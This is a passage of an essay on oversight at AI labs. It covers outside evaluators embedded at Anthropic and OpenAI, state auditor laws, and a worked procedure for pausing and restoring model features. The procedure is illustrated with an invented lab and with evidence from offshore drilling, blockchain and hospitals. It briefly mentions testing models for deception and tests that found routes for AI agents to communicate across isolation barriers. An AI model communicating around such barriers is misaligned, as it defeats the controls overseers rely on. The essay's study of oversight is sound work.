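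Anthropic later agreed to better terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. The terms seem to have shifted quickly. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes people familiar with the talks who said that both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

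In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the table compares Apollo's terms with those of the two earlier arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | July and August, three weeks | Since October | Four months, agreed in November |
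| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Access | Internal code, documents, some staff | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and staff whom OpenAI chooses |
| Publication | A broad summary, with redactions the evaluators can't disclose | METR decides, and can contest redactions | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

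Apollo's terms include a rule for spoken evidence that is close to what an auditor needs for an order given by telephone. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo may say so.

In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access, and Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements fall well short of that. He also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important omission for directives, because an assessor could spend four months studying whether a model is deceptive and never learn whether OpenAI had kept to the conditions for ending its September pause.

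More access would also help little without more time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation got two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

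Both labs also choose who examines them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Still, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and published its view that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic invited METR in.

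### Laws on auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law will require developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the United States, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit duty begins a year later.

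MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, a commentary written before the governor signed the bill, says the auditor will check whether the company complies with its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The company must publish a summary. OpenAI's November agreements lack this check. A directive record would greatly reduce the auditor's work, because the auditor could pick twenty orders, ask for the proofs and compare the orders with the server settings. But a lab with a vague framework can easily comply, and the company still hires the auditor.

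California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. One sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and the other creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A June version of the registry bill, summarised by CalMatters, gave the state until 1 January 2029 to set up the registry. If the final law kept that date, companies covered by the Illinois act may have to choose their first auditors before the registry exists.

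## A revision procedure for an AI lab, worked through once

The procedure below is a proposal that nobody has yet tried as a whole. It applies to orders from a government as well as a lab's own.

1. The duty officer, who is on call for safety decisions, checks that the order is genuine.
2. She asks the issuer what the order covers, why it is necessary and what would end it.
3. She chooses the narrowest restriction that complies.
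4. She logs the restriction and sends it to everyone who has to apply it.
5. Her staff count the acknowledgements and test whether the restriction works.
6. By a set date, somebody who took no part in the decision reviews it, comparing the cost of each further day with the cost of lifting it wrongly.
7. Two people from different parts of the lab must approve any loosening, whether partial or full.
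8. The lab sends out the change the same way it sent the restriction, and explains it publicly that day.

### Friday evening

At 5.20 pm on Friday 8 May, the invented lab receives an emailed letter that appears to come from the national cybersecurity agency, with an order to stop customers abroad from using "the security functions" of its newest model, effective immediately. Customers reach the model through 40 points of service, each with its own access settings. The lab runs 22 of these and resellers run 18.

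| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5.20 | The letter arrives |
| 5.23 | The duty officer phones the agency |
| 5.30 | An official confirms the letter and its reference number |
| 5.41 | They agree on what the order covers |
| 5.48 | She logs Directive 58, version 1 |
| 5.50 | She sends it to all 40 points of service |
| 6.05 | 38 have acknowledged it |
| 6.22 | Staff finish testing those 38 |
| 6.50 | The last two have lost access, because their permissions have expired |

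She phones a number from the lab's own list, since a forger could have put a false one in the letter. If nobody had answered within ten minutes, she could have imposed a restriction on her own authority, provided the danger was plausible. At the 4 units a day used in the earlier pause example, an hour of needless restriction would lose about 0.17 units.

"Security functions" could mean anything from explaining a firewall to writing attack code. The official says the agency means the code scanner, a tool that searches programs for flaws, because a criminal group abroad has used it on hospital equipment. He promises the evidence by Monday but can't say what would end the order. She logs all his answers, including the last one, and emails him her understanding of the order so he can correct any mistakes.

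She then has four options:

| Option | Does it comply? | Who loses access needlessly? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model everywhere | Yes | Every customer at home, and everyone abroad who doesn't use the scanner |
| Block the model abroad | Only if the lab knows where its customers are | Everyone abroad who doesn't use the scanner |
| Switch off the scanner for accounts with a foreign address | No, because a customer abroad can give a false address | Nobody |
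| Switch off the scanner for everyone whose home address the lab hasn't verified | Yes | 700 customers at home |

She chooses the last.

Some evidence on narrow restrictions comes from blockchain protocols, programs that hold and move money on a ledger shared by many computers. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, examined 52 emergency interventions whose details they could verify, most of them responses to thefts. Restrictions on single accounts or features contained the damage at least as well as restrictions on a whole protocol or network, and took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for the broader restrictions. People may have used the broader restrictions on worse attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that narrow ones work better.

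A narrow restriction can also leave a way around it. In November 2025 Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's accounts within two hours. The freeze stopped direct transfers but not signed approvals that let another account collect the money, and 78.5% of it was lost. The invented lab therefore tests the scanner through its app, its API and each reseller.

One of the 38 points that acknowledged the order fails the test because a server there hasn't loaded the new settings. Staff fix it by 6.22. The two points that haven't acknowledged the order belong to resellers whose emergency contacts don't answer. The resellers' permissions to offer the scanner last an hour, and the lab stopped renewing them at 5.50.

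After 6.05, customers run 9 scans at the faulty point and 31 at the silent ones. At that rate, they would have run about a thousand scans if the resellers' permissions had lasted a day.

### The review and the two liftings

On Monday, the third day, the head of data protection reviews the restriction. She took no part in Friday's decision. The agency's evidence shows that the group used stolen company identities to open new accounts. Each day, the restriction most hurts hospitals abroad, which use the scanner to check their own equipment. She recommends exempting 60 hospitals that the lab has already vetted.

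The lab can't do this alone, because the agency's order is still in force. The agency agrees in writing that afternoon. The head of infrastructure security and a lawyer from the compliance team then each read the evidence and write down a decision before seeing the other's. They report to different executives, and neither earns a bonus from sales. Both approve, and version 2 goes to all 40 points of service.

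The lab and the agency also agree that the exit condition is met when an outside team tries 300 times to open an account with stolen details and fails every time. In the first round, four attempts succeed. The lab repairs its checks, the team adds new methods, and every attempt in the second round fails.

The team also looks for routes the criminals never used. The Tribune reports that OpenAI's tests before its October restart uncovered unexpected routes, such as ways for agents to communicate across the barriers meant to isolate them.

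The agency withdraws its order on Tuesday 19 May. This permits the lab to restore the scanner but doesn't show that it is safe to do so, so the two reviewers decide again. On Wednesday the lab sends version 3 and publishes this:

> On 8 May the national cybersecurity agency ordered us to stop customers abroad from using our code scanner. Criminals had used it, through accounts opened with stolen identities, to look for flaws in hospital equipment. We switched it off for everyone whose home address we had not verified, including 700 domestic customers. Two resellers kept it running for up to an hour longer. On 11 May the agency let us exempt 60 hospitals. It withdrew the order yesterday, and we restored the scanner at noon today. Our new checks stopped all 300 attempts to open an account with stolen details, after an earlier version had let four through. Our auditor has read the agency's evidence,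 which we cannot publish.

The lab mentions the slow resellers and the failed first test in the notice because it would look evasive if it left them out and somebody found them in the log. Customers can also tell from the notice that the lab's restriction went further than the agency's order.

### One person to pause, two to resume

The duty officer acted alone in restricting the scanner, but the lab needed two approvals to restore it because wrongly restoring it can cause irreversible harm.

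Suppose twelve people can each order a pause, and each does so needlessly once a year for three hours. If a day's pause causes a loss of 4 units, these pauses cause a loss of 6 units a year. If one missed danger causes a loss of 200 units, the arrangement breaks even by preventing one every 33 years.

Suppose each of the two reviewers approves 10% of the resumptions that should be rejected. If they judge independently, both approve only 1% of them. But they may have read the same flawed test report, or know that the chief executive wants the model back by Monday. If so, the second reviewer is more likely to make the same mistake as the first.

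Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants have a method for this, called THERP. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) sets out its five levels of dependence between two people's errors. When both people have the same error rate, each level amounts to assuming that the second person copies the first in a certain share of cases and judges independently in the rest. If that share is *s* and each reviewer has a 0.1 probability of approving a wrong resumption, both approve it with probability 0.1 × (*s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*)).

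| Dependence in THERP | How often the second reviewer copies the first | Both approve a wrong resumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Never | 1% |
| Low | One time in 20 | 1.45% |
| Moderate | One time in 7 | 2.3% |
| High | Every other time | 5.5% |
| Complete | Always | 10% |

The method is a rough guide. Herberger and Boring show that its equations contradict the laws of probability unless both people have the same error rate, as they do here.

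A second reviewer also causes delay. Suppose one in five requests to resume is wrong, and approving a wrong one causes a loss of 200 units. The second reviewer takes half a day. Each reviewer refuses 10% of safe requests, and each such refusal prolongs the pause by three days. The table gives the average loss per request, leaving out safe requests that a single reviewer would have refused.

| | One reviewer | Two, independent | Two, the second copying half the time |
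|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 4.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Waiting for the second reviewer | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Extra refusals of safe requests | – | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The second reviewer is worth having only if the two are fairly independent. But if the harm is irreparable and counts as 2,000 units, the total is 40 with one reviewer, 6.9 with two independent reviewers, and 24.4 if the second copies the first half the time, so even a reviewer who copies that often is worth the wait. The lab should therefore require two approvals when a wrong resumption could do lasting harm, and let one person lift a restriction when the lab could easily repair the damage from a mistake.

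Independence is hard to achieve when everyone owns shares in the lab. An older report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that reducing each person's error rate, or using a different type of system, may often be better than trying to make people's errors less dependent. A fixed test that nobody can overrule is a check of a different type. Sales targets may influence the people who design the test, but they can't affect it once it is fixed.

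### How such rules have worked elsewhere

The closest legal model comes from offshore drilling. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), anyone on a rig may stop work that creates an imminent danger, and others must obey at once. Only the person with "ultimate work authority" may let work resume, and that decision must be recorded in writing as soon as practicable. Everyone must know who holds this authority, including when it passes to someone else.

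Hurwitz, writing in *Offshore* magazine, notes that the regulator wanted work to be restarted by someone with broader responsibilities than the supervisor of the task. He adds that one could object that the supervisor who shut the work down is the more logical choice. In a lab, the research lead knows the most about a stopped training run but also has the most to gain from restarting it.

The power to stop work has worked poorly when people don't recognise a danger or fear the consequences of acting. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed eleven people in 2010, BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, let any employee stop work. Occupational Health & Safety's *Unmanaged Risk in the Gulf* (2011) reports that investigators named the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as one of the causes.

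The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates industrial accidents. Its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) recounts that supervisors on the rig had doubted whether the crew recognised major hazards, and quotes one person as saying "they don't know what they don't know." Before a fatal explosion on a Black Elk Energy platform in 2012, contractors didn't stop work because they feared losing their jobs. The CSB argues that losing a critical safety barrier should be enough to stop work, even when no danger is imminent. In an AI lab, a failure of the system that monitors its agents would count as such a loss.

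These cases concern stopping, so they can't show whether reserving the restart for one senior person prevents accidents. The blockchain cases offer some evidence on who should stop and who should restart. According to Elem and Talmon, a small group holding the keys contained attacks in a median of about 30 minutes and an appointed committee in 60 to 90, while a full vote took days or weeks. The committees were more successful, at 54.4% against 38.0% for key holders, but there were only nine committee cases. Full votes mostly dealt with recovery after someone else had stopped the damage.

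In May 2025, the companies and individuals that run the Sui network froze $162 million in stolen funds. A vote then authorised the network to recover the money, with 90.9% of the voting power in favour. *Axient* (2026), a design for a trading protocol, also separates the initial stop from the later decision, and builds that separation into software. A guardian can pause all the risky functions at once, but lifting the pause requires a governance decision and a compulsory delay.

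The US military has long required two people for work on nuclear weapons. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota nevertheless loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing the missiles carried no warheads. Several crews in turn skipped a required check or did only part of it, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

Hospitals provide better numbers, because nurses often have to check one another's medication. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one checker and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. If the second nurse had caught nine errors in ten, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a similar 30% reduction in missed doses, but cites a systematic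 review that judged the overall evidence for double-checking insufficient.

The second check may do so little because it is rarely independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that nurses did the required check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. Usually the first nurse influenced the second, and these checks didn't significantly reduce errors. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a researcher who observed children's wards called the process "performative at best". One nurse said of a familiar dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and saw no point in checking it again.

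A lab's reviewers could fall into the same habit by the tenth request. The remedy for nurses is to have the second nurse start from the original prescription and see the first nurse's work only afterwards. The lab's second reviewer should likewise start from the order and the raw test results, without the first reviewer's summary.

### Drills and their measures

The US offshore rules require drills based on realistic scenarios, and an analysis of each drill to find weaknesses. A lab could hold a drill every three months and measure five things. The targets below are proposals, and the last column gives the invented lab's results from its April drills and from Friday 8 May.

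| Measure | Target | Invented lab |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a false order | A correction to every recipient within 10 minutes | 14 minutes in April |
| Recipients who acknowledge an order | 95% within 15 minutes, and the rest cut off within 60 | 38 of 40, and the other two cut off by 6.50 |
| Actions taken on an outdated order | None after 60 minutes | 40 scans between 6.05 and 6.50, and none later |
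| Questions an outsider can answer from the record alone | 9 of 10 within a day | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong requests the second reviewer approves after seeing a first approval | At most 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 in April |

Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert, but ten is realistic for a lab that has written its correction in advance.

For the fourth measure, the lab gives the log to someone who wasn't involved and asks them ten questions, such as who issued the order, what that person knew at the time and when each reseller complied. In Friday's case, the outsider can't tell from the log why the agency suspected this group, or who at the silent resellers first read the message. Only the lab's auditor may see the agency's evidence, but the lab can fix the second gap by asking resellers to name the person who acknowledges an order.

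The last measure tests the second reviewer's independence directly. Staff prepare 20 requests that a careful reviewer should refuse and attach a false approval from a first reviewer to each. An independent reviewer with a 10% error rate would wrongly approve about 2 of them, and one who copies the first reviewer half the time would wrongly approve about 11. If the second reviewer approves 7, the lab can estimate that they copy a little over a quarter of the time, in which case both reviewers would approve a wrong resumption about 3.5% of the time. Twenty requests give only a rough estimate, but they can show whether the second review is more than a formality.

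A drill like this can be uncomfortable. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, participants performed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. A lab should tell staff that drills happen and use the results to improve the procedure, not to rank people.

Drills can also cause accidents, as Hawaii's did. Drill orders should carry a digital signature that the live points of service reject, so that someone who mistakes a drill for an emergency can't restrict the real model.

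### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A restriction misses a route | A test request succeeds at a point of service that acknowledged the order |
| The second approval is a formality | It arrives within minutes or repeats the first reviewer's wording |
| The power to pause has lapsed | The duty officer's access has expired, or the list names someone who has left |
| A repair exists but nobody has sent it out | The log has an entry for the repair, but the points of service still run the old version |
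| Staff are afraid to pause | The number of pauses falls while the number of incidents doesn't |
| Staff write reasons afterwards | The gap between decisions and log entries grows |
| Nobody is responsible for a restriction | Its review date passes without a new entry |

When thieves attacked the trading protocol Balancer in November 2025, its developers could no longer pause some of its pools of money. They had limited the period in which they could pause each pool, to reassure users that nobody would control the pools forever. According to Elem and Talmon, the developers could pause newer pools and contain the loss, but the theft succeeded in older pools, where the period had run out. A lab's own power to withdraw a permission should therefore never expire.

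A fix can exist without reaching users, as happened with Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers corrected the cause of a serious flaw in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security risk. They did not release a new version at the time, so users stayed exposed until OpenAI found the flaw during its autumn tests and reported it, according to The Straits Times.

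### Commercial pressure, candour and delay

Under this procedure, only pausing is easy. Anyone who wants a restriction lifted has to persuade two people who don't work in sales, and the log records who made the request. These requirements make the lab less likely to reverse an order just because the sales department complains.

The pressure may instead affect the decision to pause, and one frightened person is enough to prevent a pause. At the Tosco refinery in California, the CSB found that some workers felt pressure not to stop work because stopping would mean lost production. A duty officer deciding whether to restrict a model just before a product launch may feel the same pressure.

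The US offshore rules forbid reprisals but also make workers responsible for stopping dangerous work, so workers can be blamed for not stopping. In Britain and Norway, workers' safety representatives have no duty to stop work, and Norwegian law protects them from liability for any resulting loss if they do. The lab could likewise promise in writing not to punish anyone for pausing, or not pausing, in good faith, though staff will have little reason to trust the promise until someone has paused a valuable model and kept their job.

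Detailed records may also make people write less honestly, since a court or journalist might read them. The CSB warns that blame makes workers defensive and reduces reporting. The records carry legal risk too, because a lab can't hide a fact by sending it to its legal department. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts.

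The lab can reduce the problem by keeping speculation about who was at fault out of the directive record. Staff can discuss what went wrong in a separate review that doesn't name the person who made the mistake. They will still be somewhat less candid, but a lab without records can't prove that it acted sensibly.

The remaining objection is that extra approvals can slow urgent fixes. This applies only when the fix is to lift a restriction, since one person can impose one. Suppose a hospital abroad is under attack on a Saturday night and needs the restricted scanner to find the flaw the attackers are using. The lab should keep two reviewers on call for such cases. If they took 90 minutes, as the slower blockchain committees did, the loss from waiting would be only 0.25 units at the usual daily rate, but the hospital's actual loss could be far greater.

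When someone's life is in danger, the lab could therefore let one person restore a single customer's access for one hour. The permission would expire unless a second person renewed it. On that Saturday the agency's order would still be in force, so the duty officer would also have to reach the official who confirmed it. She should ask him for a weekend number during their call on Friday.
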